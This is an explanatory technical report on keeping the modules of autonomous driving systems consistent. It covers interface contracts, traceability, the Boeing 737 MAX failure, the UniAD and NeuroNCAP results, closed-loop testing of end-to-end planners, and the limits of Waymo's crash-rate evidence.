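The rule behind Waymo's school bus fault became dangerous without anyone editing it, because the predictions it relied on had changed. Engineers who favour system-wide consistency try to record such dependencies during development, so that anyone changing a module can see which others depend on its behaviour.

### One model and one vocabulary

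On many projects, the perception specification, the planning specification and the safety analysis each contain their own copy of a figure such as the detection range. If one team changes its copy, someone has to remember to update the others. In model-based engineering, the teams share a single system model, which is a database of the system's modules, interfaces and requirements. They produce their diagrams and documents from this model, so the detection range is recorded in only one place. This prevents conflicting copies, but the shared figure can still be wrong for every team.

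Engineers also use traceability, which means linking each hazard to the requirements that address it, each requirement to the modules that implement it, and each module to its tests. For example, the robotaxi must be able to stop within the road it knows to be clear. Engineers would link that rule to a detection range, a maximum delay and a minimum braking rate, and link each of those to its tests. An engineer who replaces the perception network can follow the links to find which tests to rerun and which safety arguments to review.

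Schubert and colleagues propose a procedure for agreeing on interfaces, prompted by their own project's trouble working out what information each group needed. Safety engineers work down from hazards to the quantities that modules should report, while specialists in each module work up from the ways it can fail. Coordinators reconcile the results, and the groups record them in a document that specifies the data, their meaning and their timing. The specialists matter because systematic methods often rest on unstated assumptions that only an expert may notice. The procedure is based on experience in one research project, without a comparison to projects that did not use it, so it is hard to say how many faults it prevents.

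Some requirements can be precise enough for a computer to check. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, give the example of a drone with an emergency parachute. Whenever the battery is low and the drone is in the air, the parachute must open within a time limit Δ:

G(battery_low ∧ airborne → F[0,Δ] deployed)

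G means "always" and F[0,Δ] means "at some moment in the next Δ seconds". The drone's software opened the parachute only between a minimum and a maximum altitude. This restriction contradicts the requirement, though it may have seemed a sensible precaution to whoever wrote it. A program that compares simulated flights with the formula will find the contradiction. Sayom and Garcia already knew about this flaw, so their demonstration does not show how many unknown flaws the method would find.

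Teams also need a shared vocabulary for the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose the perception team tests its network in "light rain", meaning up to 2 millimetres an hour, and the operations team sends cars out in "light rain", meaning the wipers are on their slow setting. Both teams follow the same document, but the cars still drive in rain in which nobody tested the network. A vocabulary with measurable limits would prevent this.

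### A contract for stopping

A contract makes a module's assumptions explicit. It is a pair (A, G), where A is what the module assumes about its inputs and surroundings and G is what it guarantees about its outputs. A module satisfies the contract if G is true whenever A is true. If A is false, the contract places no obligation on the module.

Two operations make contracts useful:

- **Refinement** tests whether a new module can replace an old one. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A′ is true whenever A is, and G′ is at least as strict as G. The new module must assume no more and guarantee no less.
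- **Composition** joins two modules. The pair guarantees both G₁ and G₂. Its assumption is the weakest condition A such that A together with G₂ ensures A₁, and A together with G₁ ensures A₂. Each module's guarantee can therefore meet part of the other's assumption, and the outside world has to meet the rest.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and its brakes engage 0.5 seconds after a person comes within detection range. The car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres in that time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the car needs 26.25 metres to stop. The interface specification does not mention delay, but it requires perception to detect people at 30 metres, which leaves 3.75 metres to spare.

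The perception team then installs a new model that still detects people at 30 metres but takes 0.4 seconds longer. The model meets the interface specification, and every module has passed its own tests. But the car now needs 15 × 0.9 + 18.75 = 32.25 metres to stop, so it would hit a person standing 30 metres away at about 5 metres per second, or 12 mph.

Contracts that include delay could divide up the original half-second like this:

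| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The person is in plain view, in conditions within the operational design domain | The person's position reaches the planner within 0.2 s of the person coming within 30 m |
| Planning | Positions arrive within 0.2 s | The brake command follows within 0.1 s |
| Brakes | The road is dry | Braking reaches 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of the command |

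The new perception model can guarantee only 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the 0.2 seconds in the old contract. Its contract therefore does not refine the old one, and the engineers can see the problem before the car moves.

They might reasonably object that 0.2 seconds is stricter than necessary, since the car had 3.75 metres to spare. At 15 metres per second, the car covers that distance in 0.25 seconds, so perception could take up to 0.45 seconds. The engineers could relax the contract to 0.45 seconds, but the new model would still fail it. They could also keep the new model and reduce the car's top speed to 14.3 metres per second, at which it can stop in 30 metres even with the longer delay. The car would be only about 1.5 mph slower, which might be worthwhile if the new model misses fewer people.

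Working out what one module must guarantee when the rest of the system is fixed is an operation called the quotient. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) computes it for a vehicle that must keep a safe distance *d*ₛ from whatever is ahead. The vehicle follows a speed command *u* to within an error ε, and a supervisor chooses the command. If the distance ahead is *d* and the supervisor updates its command every Δ*t* seconds, a sufficient limit is

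*u* ≤ (*d* − *d*ₛ) ÷ Δ*t* − ε

A vehicle that obeys this limit cannot use up more than the spare distance before the next command. The contract also requires the supervisor to keep returning to a minimum speed as long as the road keeps clearing. Without that clause, a supervisor that never let the vehicle move would satisfy the contract.

A contract can expose a fault only if its writers included the relevant assumption. On a wet road where the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35.6 metres to stop even with the old perception model. Engineers can catch this because the brake contract states that it assumes a dry road, but they could easily have left that assumption out, just as the original specification left out delay. Someone also has to enforce the contract. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though its interface specification required metric units.

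### Driving rules that are safe in combination

Contracts can govern driving rules as well as data. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) build an autopilot from separate driving policies and prove that it stays safe as it switches between them. They sort every driving situation into three types: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. At a merge or junction, the car stays able to stop before the entry point until the way is clear, then accelerates through.

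A merge is "clear" when the nearest approaching vehicle is at least *V* × *t* + B(*V*) away, where *V* is the speed limit on the other road, *t* is the time the car needs to get through the merge, and B(*V*) is the distance needed to stop from speed *V*. With a limit of 15 metres per second, 4 seconds to get through and a braking distance of 18.75 metres, the vehicle must be at least 78.75 metres away. After those 4 seconds, the approaching driver would still have room to stop short of the merge.

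Rules like this give each vehicle a stretch of road that overlaps with no other vehicle's stretch. Bozga and Sifakis prove that if the stretches don't overlap at the start and all vehicles follow their policies, the stretches will never overlap. Engineers can check each policy separately, then check some simple conditions on the transitions between policies. This is relevant to conflicts between rules, such as the conflict behind the school bus fault.

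The proof depends on some strong assumptions about the world. A separate perception module has to supply a correct map of the surroundings, and other vehicles have to obey the traffic rules, including speed limits. If the approaching driver in the example is speeding at 20 metres per second, a safe gap would be about 113 metres, so the car might pull out with too little room and collide, although the other driver would be legally at fault. The model's only obstacles are vehicles and traffic signals, so it does not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Bozga and Sifakis leave implementation and testing in simulation to future work. Their result shows that consistent rules can exclude a class of collisions in a simplified world, but it does not yet show how much of real driving that world represents.

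### What a learned module can guarantee

A correct map of the surroundings is especially hard to guarantee because nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian", whereas an engineer can specify a brake in one line. The specification would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume, a person lying in the road and a pair of legs visible beneath a van door, but exclude statues and life-size advertisements. Because engineers cannot write such a rule, they train a network on labelled examples and can only test it on more examples. They can therefore offer only a statistical guarantee, such as detecting 99% of people under stated conditions.

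*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a partial substitute called a perception contract. For each true state of the car, the contract gives a set of outputs that the perception module may produce. If the car is 0.3 metres left of the lane's centre, the contract might allow any reported position between 0.1 and 0.5 metres left. The car stays in its lane if the module's outputs always fall within the set and the steering can keep the car there for every output in the set. Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically without defining what a lane looks like in a camera image. They still need evidence for the first, which for a neural network usually means testing. The method also seems better suited to measurements such as lane position than to detecting pedestrians, where the worst error is to miss someone entirely.

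A single detection rate can hide large differences between conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations by weather and time of day and write a separate statistical guarantee for each. They tested a standard object detector on a public set of driving images:

| Conditions | People in the images | People detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
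| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

A planner designed around the overall detection rate of 65% would rely on a figure far too high for fog. Herd and colleagues estimate the rate in fog at 25%. Their method starts with one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss, so the calculation is (5 + 1) ÷ (22 + 2). This prevents extreme conclusions from tiny samples. For example, the test images contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the method gives a detection rate of 33% with very high uncertainty instead of zero.

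Even with only 22 people, a true rate of 65% in fog would be very unlikely if the detections were independent. They may not be, since several of those people could appear in the same image. A distant figure half hidden by a tree also counts the same as a child directly in front of the car, so these percentages do not measure how often a car would fail to brake.

More detailed conditions would help, but they rapidly multiply the number of situations the data must cover. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most with few examples or none. Mislabelled weather can also distort the estimates, which is another reason for everyone to use the same definition of "fog". When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose. They also tested only one module at a time. They left for later work the use of perception's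 guarantee as evidence for the planner's assumption, which is where an interface fault would show up.

### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines guarantees across modules. If one module's guarantee holds with probability *p*₁ and another's with probability *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. For 99% and 98%, that is 97%. Unlike multiplying probabilities in a fault tree, this calculation does not require the failures to be independent. However, the combined guarantee weakens as modules are added. For ten modules at 99% each, it is only 90%.

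Vin and colleagues' main example is an automatic emergency brake with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera that each measure the distance to the car ahead. The system uses the median, the middle of the three readings. If two readings are within half a metre of the truth, the median must be too, however wrong the third is. Vin and colleagues assume that the makers guarantee the radar's accuracy for cars that are wide enough and the laser's accuracy in air free of rain and snow. Both conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes. In those scenes the guarantees prove that the median is accurate, so all the testing time could go to the other 65%.

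After eight hours of simulation, the analysis with contracts showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Eight hours of testing the whole system supported a figure of only 91.55% at the same confidence. The analysis with contracts gave a stronger result after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% with contracts and 99.61% with whole-system testing.

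These measured benefits of describing a system as modules with contracts concern what engineers can demonstrate. The simulated brake was equally safe under both analyses, and the experiment did not count interface faults. The sensors were also simple models that added errors to the true distance. The simulated camera added a small random error instead of using a trained network, whose errors would not be so simple.

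Vin and colleagues expect to save more work when something changes, because engineers would have to retest only the affected modules. That would matter for learned modules, which companies retrain often. But the saving depends on the contracts being complete. If they leave out delay, engineers will skip the test that would have revealed the slower perception model.

### Proofs and code written by AI

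Writing proofs by hand is slow, which has limited the use of contracts. Vin and colleagues spent significant time on the proofs for the emergency brake. The drone was about as complex, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote its proofs in a few minutes. The team's software generates the statement to prove from the contract, and a separate program called Lean checks the proof and rejects it if it is faulty, regardless of who wrote it.

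This makes written assumptions easier to check. InfoQ's *Comprehension as an Architectural Characteristic* raises a concern about unwritten ones, arguing that engineers' shared understanding of a system decays as AI tools produce more of its code. This is an opinion, but a plausible one. Suppose an engineer asks a coding tool to make pedestrian detection steadier, and the tool, working only with the perception module's files, averages the results over several camera frames. Detection improves and the module's tests pass, but the averaging adds 0.4 seconds of delay. A human programmer could make the same change, though one who had sat in meetings with the planning team might remember that timing mattered.

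An automatic contract check would catch the change in either case. The drone example is weak evidence about what AI tools do without such a check, because the system was small and people had already written its contracts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer, had pushed the nose down in both. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make, and later modified it to act at low speeds too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA (the US aviation regulator), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS evolved from a "relatively benign system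 to a much more aggressive system".

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS on the 737 Max more power to turn the nose down in some conditions, but not everyone who relied on the earlier design learned of the change. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that the inspector general called this a "varied understanding of the final flight control design".

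In its safety analysis, Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately correct strong forces on the controls by adjusting the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. The crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. MCAS could not compare sensors and reject a bad reading, and a false reading of the wing's angle to the airflow could set off other cockpit warnings at the same time. The joint review found that adding MCAS had invalidated the assumptions about how crews would respond to such a reading in some conditions. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them. The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated MCAS commands and how much authority MCAS had over the trim among the safety issues.

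In contract terms, the certification and training staff relied on a guarantee that MCAS would seldom act and have limited effect. The new version of MCAS guaranteed less, so it did not refine the old one. A contract that listed everyone who relied on it would have shown whose work needed rechecking.

Boeing had, however, chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry guideline meant to catch errors in requirements and unintended interactions between systems. The joint review still found that the safety analyses were scattered over several documents and that important assumptions were in internal Boeing papers that the FAA did not receive. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing and the FAA followed established certification processes, but that a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS still resulted.

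Some of the misunderstanding may have been intended, and a shared system model offers little protection if the people who fill it in want a change to look minor. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification to an existing function called speed trim. AINonline (2020) reports that the FAA therefore gave it little emphasis and concentrated on items it considered riskier, such as the larger engines. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, quote a document in a letter to the inspector general. The document concerns keeping a presentation to European regulators consistent with the "intent that MCAS is an addition to Speed Trim".

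Sharing the information would not by itself have added a second sensor, because someone would still have had to decide that the design was unsafe and change it. The joint review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to safer design changes. The team made this judgement after two crashes, but a reviewer who knew about both the single sensor and the increased authority would have had good reason to ask for a second sensor.

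## Does training the modules together make them agree?

End-to-end training needs no written contract between the modules. It uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust all of them at once, so the perception module can learn to pass on useful information that nobody could have specified.

### Passing the error back

A neural network calculates its output using adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights to reduce an error. In a toy version of the robotaxi, each module has one weight:

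- Perception multiplies a sensor signal of 2 by its weight, 0.5, and reports that a pedestrian is moving towards the lane at 1 metre per second.
- Prediction multiplies that speed by 2 and forecasts that she will move 2 metres.
- Planning multiplies the forecast by 1.5 and brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

The human driver in the recording braked at 6, so the planner was off by 3 and the squared error *L* is 9. The training program works backwards from this error, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much *L* would change with a small change in each number:

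- braking: 2 × (3 − 6) = −6
- forecast: −6 × 1.5 = −9
- reported speed: −9 × 2 = −18
- perception's weight: −18 × 2 = −36

The same method gives −9 for prediction's weight and −12 for planning's. The minus signs mean that raising each weight would reduce the error. If the program raises each weight by a hundredth of these amounts, the weights become 0.86, 2.09 and 1.62, and the car brakes at about 5.8.

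Perception's weight changed the most, but its original output may have been correct. Perception now outputs a speed of 1.72 metres per second. If the pedestrian was actually walking at 1 metre per second, the car brakes better because of a false speed. Modules trained this way can work well together even when their intermediate values are false. To prevent this, engineers can add an error for each intermediate output, such as the difference between the estimated speed and the true one, and train the network to reduce all the errors together.

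The error can only pass back through calculations whose output changes when their input changes slightly. Suppose a tracker deletes every detection with a confidence below 50%. Raising a detection's confidence from 30% to 31% changes nothing in the later modules, so training gets no signal that the detection mattered.

### Object lists and learned encodings

In a modular car, perception usually gives the planner a list of objects, with a type, position, size and speed for each. Engineers can read the list, log it and compare it with what was on the street. But the list omits any information that doesn't fit these fields. For example, perception might detect a pedestrian with 40% confidence from a pair of shoes beneath a parked van. If the cut-off for listing an object is 50%, the planner receives the same list as it would if nobody were there.

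A learned interface replaces the list with the network's internal encoding, which can keep the weak evidence of the shoes if that evidence helps the planner. However, the numbers in the encoding have no defined units, and retraining can change what they mean. An engineer who replaces the perception module may therefore also have to retrain the planner.

Engineers can train another network to recover some of the meaning of the encodings. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the internal encodings of UniAD, a research system, and predicts whether its planned path is dangerous. In simulated near-crashes, one version of the monitor ranked a dangerous moment above a safe one about 87% of the time. The encodings therefore contained information about danger, even when the planner had chosen a dangerous path. A version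 of the monitor missed one case in which UniAD had not detected the bus ahead, so the encodings probably contained little evidence of the bus.

### UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls a conceptual turning point for the field. UniAD combines images from several cameras into an encoding of the scene as seen from above. Four modules then track objects, map the road, forecast how objects will move and predict which areas they will occupy. A planner uses their results to choose the car's path.

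The modules exchange learned encodings called queries. Each object has its own query, which follows it from frame to frame, and another query represents the car itself. Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping modules for 6 passes through the data, then trained all the modules together for 20, because they found this more stable.

They also trained versions with parts missing or disconnected. They tested each version on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by measuring how far each planned path was from the human driver's and how often following it would have caused a collision.

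| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Planned collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All five tasks, with separate outputs from a shared encoding | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasts and planner, connected | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All five tasks, connected | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The second and fourth versions are the most useful to compare because they had the same data and the same five tasks. Connecting the tasks cut planned collisions by more than half, while the main tracking score barely changed (0.356 and 0.358). The improvement therefore seems to have come more from how the planner used the information than from better perception.

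The connected version also gave an object a new identity less often, 641 times compared with 893. The same fault made the pedestrian behind the van's mirror look like a new, stationary object. But the count ranged from 641 to 1,057 across the versions with tracking, with no clear pattern, so some of the difference may be chance.

Even the disconnected version trained its tasks together on a shared encoding, so this is still not a comparison of joint and separate training. Connecting the tasks may also have changed the size of the network.

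### Good scores without cameras

A larger problem is that the test is open-loop. The planner runs on a recorded drive, where its choices never move the car, so it never has to deal with the consequences of a small mistake. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out each plan and shows the planner the resulting view.

Within months of UniAD's first release, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) showed that the recorded test was undemanding. Its planner received the car's own past motion but no camera or lidar data, and performed about as well as planners with perception.

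Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the car's past path, leaving their planner with only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". Its planned collision rate was 0.37%, the same as the best of three UniAD versions in their tests, and it stayed closer to the human driver's path. They also gave blank images to VAD, a later end-to-end system. Its perception failed completely, but its plans barely changed.

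A planner without cameras can do well on nuScenes because about 74% of the dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is usually right. UniAD's cameras did help it stay on the road. On a measure that Li and colleagues added, its planned paths hit the road edge in 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the planner without cameras. But the fall in UniAD's planned collisions from 0.94% to 0.43% is weak evidence about safety, because the planner without cameras does just as well on much the same measure.

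*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) replies that recorded tests are useful if researchers choose the data and measures well. *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers a wider range of driving behaviour, gives this some support. There, the planner without cameras had the largest path error on recordings and also drove worst in closed loop.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop driving performance. But the ranking of eight planners on NAVSIM, a newer test on recorded driving that penalises collisions and leaving the road, had a correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking.

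Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo researchers, who found that error on recordings predicted closed-loop failures within one family of designs but not across families. A team can therefore use recordings to compare two versions of its own planner, but cannot reliably use them to choose between end-to-end and modular designs.

### Driving into cars it has detected

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested UniAD and VAD in closed loop. They turned 14 nuScenes drives into realistic simulations and put another car on a collision course, about four seconds away. For comparison, they paired the same systems' perception with a simple rule that kept the car's speed constant and braked if an object was detected less than two seconds ahead.

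| Share of runs ending in a collision | Stationary car | Oncoming car | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, path directly from the network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, path corrected afterwards | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's perception | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAD, path directly from the network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, path corrected afterwards | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
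| Braking rule with VAD's perception | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

UniAD's perception module detected the stationary car at least 97% of the time when it was 5 to 25 metres away, yet the planner usually drove into it. The modules had been trained together but still disagreed about whether the lane was free. VAD's training even penalised plans that conflicted with its own perception and predictions, but the resulting agreement did not carry over to near-crashes.

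Ljungbergh and colleagues blame the difference between the training data and the test. The nuScenes drives contain no collisions, and their human drivers seldom had to make an emergency stop. In the toy example, if the planner and the human driver both hold their speed, the error is zero and training changes nothing. A planner can do well on such data without learning to brake for a car in its lane.

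The corrected paths come from a conventional program that pushes each point of the planned path away from areas the network predicts will be occupied. In this report's terms, the program is an interface patch, and UniAD included it from the start. It prevented many collisions with stationary cars. But because it moved each point separately, it sometimes pushed points to the far side of an obstacle, so the car steered into the obstacle and accelerated.

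The braking rule was no better overall than the corrected UniAD. Braking alone cannot prevent a collision with an oncoming car, and the rule also failed every time with crossing cars. The simulations had no pedestrians or rain, and the other car never reacted.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) found that adding dangerous situations to the training data helped UniAD very little. After training on generated near-crashes, UniAD's error in imitating the desired response three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0 metres, but its overall collision rate in closed loop fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit fewer stationary cars but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones.

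### What the newer planners have in common

End-to-end planners have improved greatly since UniAD. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes. Its score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scores 45.8 out of 100 and completes 16% of routes without an infraction. SparseDriveV2, from 2026, scores 89.2 and completes 70%. Since both are end-to-end systems, the improvement does not show that end-to-end training is better than separate training.

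*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several planners in the AlpaSim simulator. A planner scored zero on a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its route.

| Planner | Recorded-drive score (NAVSIM, out of 100) | Closed-loop score (AlpaSim, out of 1) | Zero scores in 433 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | not given | 0.12 | 349 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
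| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.38 | 247 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |

The two planners at the bottom did far better than the rest in closed loop, though three others beat them on recordings. Both had trained in AlpaSim, where a planner has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Lao Siji is an adapted version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When Lao Siji drifted off course in simulation, a program with access to the map supplied a path back, and the network learned from that path.

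The best planner in the table, from Gao and colleagues, combined learned steering with a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to the vehicle ahead. They froze openpilot's vision network, so planning errors could not change it, and trained only about 5% of the system's weights. Without the speed rule, front collisions that were the car's fault rose from about 15 scenes to 76.

The table does not rank the designs themselves, because the other planners used their published weights and most had never trained in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues also used these 433 scenes while developing Lao Siji, which favours their system. However, Lao Siji came third in a separate competition with hidden tests.

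### Holding everything else equal

A fair test of joint training would train two copies of the same network on the same data. The planner's error would pass back into perception in one copy, while in the other the engineers would block it at the interface and train perception only on its own task. Both copies would then drive the same closed-loop routes, several times each because results vary from run to run. Neither data nor network size could explain a difference in the results.

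None of the comparisons above does this. Wang and colleagues note that their eight planners differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Data alone could explain a lot, since driving datasets vary widely in size. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies one type of end-to-end system trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving.

Direct comparisons with modular systems are rarer and no better controlled. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid entries trailed end-to-end ones on a difficult public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator. But there were few entries, they all scored extremely low, and different teams built them.

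*Beyond Planning* (2026) comes closer to the right method by repeating the training with one change at a time, though it studies the link between planning and vehicle control. The version that best imitated recorded control commands drove significantly worse in closed loop. Several other changes made no visible difference on recordings but also made the driving worse.

Even a closed-loop test needs checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The test's default controller could also replace a planner's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. This affected UniAD and VAD very differently, so part of the gap between two designs could come from the test software.

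### Waymo's shared model

Waymo combines joint training with outputs that people and programs can read. Its December 2025 post describes a Foundation Model with two input routes. The fast route combines camera, lidar and radar data, and the slower one uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, the fast route may find room to pass, while the slower one can signal that the car should turn round.

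Both routes feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates paths for the car. The parts exchange learned encodings, and errors can pass back through the whole model during training. The model also outputs objects, their properties and a map of the road in readable form. Waymo uses these outputs for safety checks while the car drives, for simulation and for evaluation.

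Waymo adapts the model into three "teacher" models. The Driver chooses the car's actions, the Simulator creates traffic situations, and the Critic looks for poor driving. The teachers are too large to run in cars or across huge numbers of simulations, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

The readable outputs avoid the choice between object lists and learned encodings, but they don't guarantee that the two agree. UniAD also produced readable outputs, and its planner drove into cars that appeared in them. Waymo addresses this with a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

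### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, says that the industry's early collections of specialised modules became unmaintainable as they grew. It also criticises the opposite extreme, pure end-to-end systems that turn raw images directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily tell how these systems reach a decision.

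Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, went further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". His account deserves weight because few companies have tried both designs and run a large driverless service. But the interview and the two posts don't specify the safety bar, which systems Waymo tested or by how much they fell short.

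Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, which the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning. If they are right, more data and better models could replace much of the engineering that Waymo has done over more than 15 years, and newer companies could put vehicles on the road sooner. The technical case is that a single learned system needs no hand-designed interfaces and can improve as it gets more data. Bozga and Sifakis also cite simplicity and lower development costs as advantages, but consider neither end-to-end nor modular designs satisfactory at present.

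All four companies have money at stake. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour a company with a long head start. Waymo's rivals need investors and regulators to believe that a faster route exists.

The two sides also differ less about joint training than the labels suggest, because Waymo trains its model end to end too. They disagree more about whether to keep readable outputs and separate checks. Waymo criticises "pure" end-to-end systems, so its criticism might not apply to a rival whose system produces readable object tracks. Researchers usually call UniAD end-to-end, for example, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* places it close to a hybrid design because it also learns intermediate tasks.

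Differences in sensors and maps also complicate the argument. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps. If a camera-only car failed to stop for a pedestrian in fog, the cause might be missing sensor data, which training the modules separately would not supply.

### What crash rates can show

Waymo's strongest evidence is its record on the road. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, the company claimed a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is Waymo's own figure, and it depends on a fair comparison with human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions.

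Such crashes are rare, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over those miles and Waymo had 2. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's long-run average over the same distance is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes. The true reduction could then be anywhere from about 3-fold, which would still be a large improvement, to about 80-fold.

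A low crash rate is evidence that the whole service is safe, including its cars, operating area and staff, but it doesn't show how much joint training contributed. In its ten lessons, Waymo also credits several types of sensor, detailed maps, the validation layer, simulation, the Critic and safety governance. A modular car with the same sensors, maps and checks might have done as well, or much worse. Peer reviewers can check whether researchers counted the crashes properly and chose a fair human benchmark, but they can't separate the effects of factors that were all present in every car.

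To separate them on the road, Waymo would need two fleets that differed only in how it trained the modules. If one fleet had a true rate of *r*₁ serious crashes per million miles and the other *r*₂, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each fleet would have to drive roughly

7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)² million miles

If one design has a serious-crash rate of 0.02 and the other 0.04, each fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles to show the difference, roughly six times the total that Waymo reported in August 2026. Minor crashes are more common and would show a difference sooner, but a design with fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer serious ones.

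Comparing Waymo's earlier and later years would not solve the problem either, because the company gained driving data and entered new cities while it gradually moved from many specialised models to a few large ones. Simulation is more practical, because Waymo could run both designs through the same scenes with the same sensors and checks. It may already have some of those results, since it says it has tried pure end-to-end systems.

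## Can the parts keep one picture of the situation while the system runs?

Before a car drives, contracts and joint training determine what its modules share. On the road, each module has to keep its own record of the situation up to date, and these records can become inconsistent even if the modules were consistent by design and none has failed.

Delay is the simplest cause. Modules can work at different rates, as *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) points out, so their latest outputs may describe different moments. Suppose the lidar module measures the position of a car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), and the camera module measures it a tenth of a second later. The two positions will be 2.5 metres apart, though both were right when measured. Software can correct for this using time stamps and the car's estimated speed, but any error in that estimate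 will cause an error in the corrected position.

Sensors also cover different areas. A lidar usually has a longer range and a wider view than a camera, so the lidar module may list a pedestrian approaching from the side well before the camera module does.

A mode change can reach one module before another. When a robotaxi stops to let a passenger out, it might switch from "driving" to "parked". If the door controller receives the change first, it unlocks the doors while the planner can still move the car. Each module follows the right rules for its current mode, but the two are in different modes.

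### A pedestrian under the car

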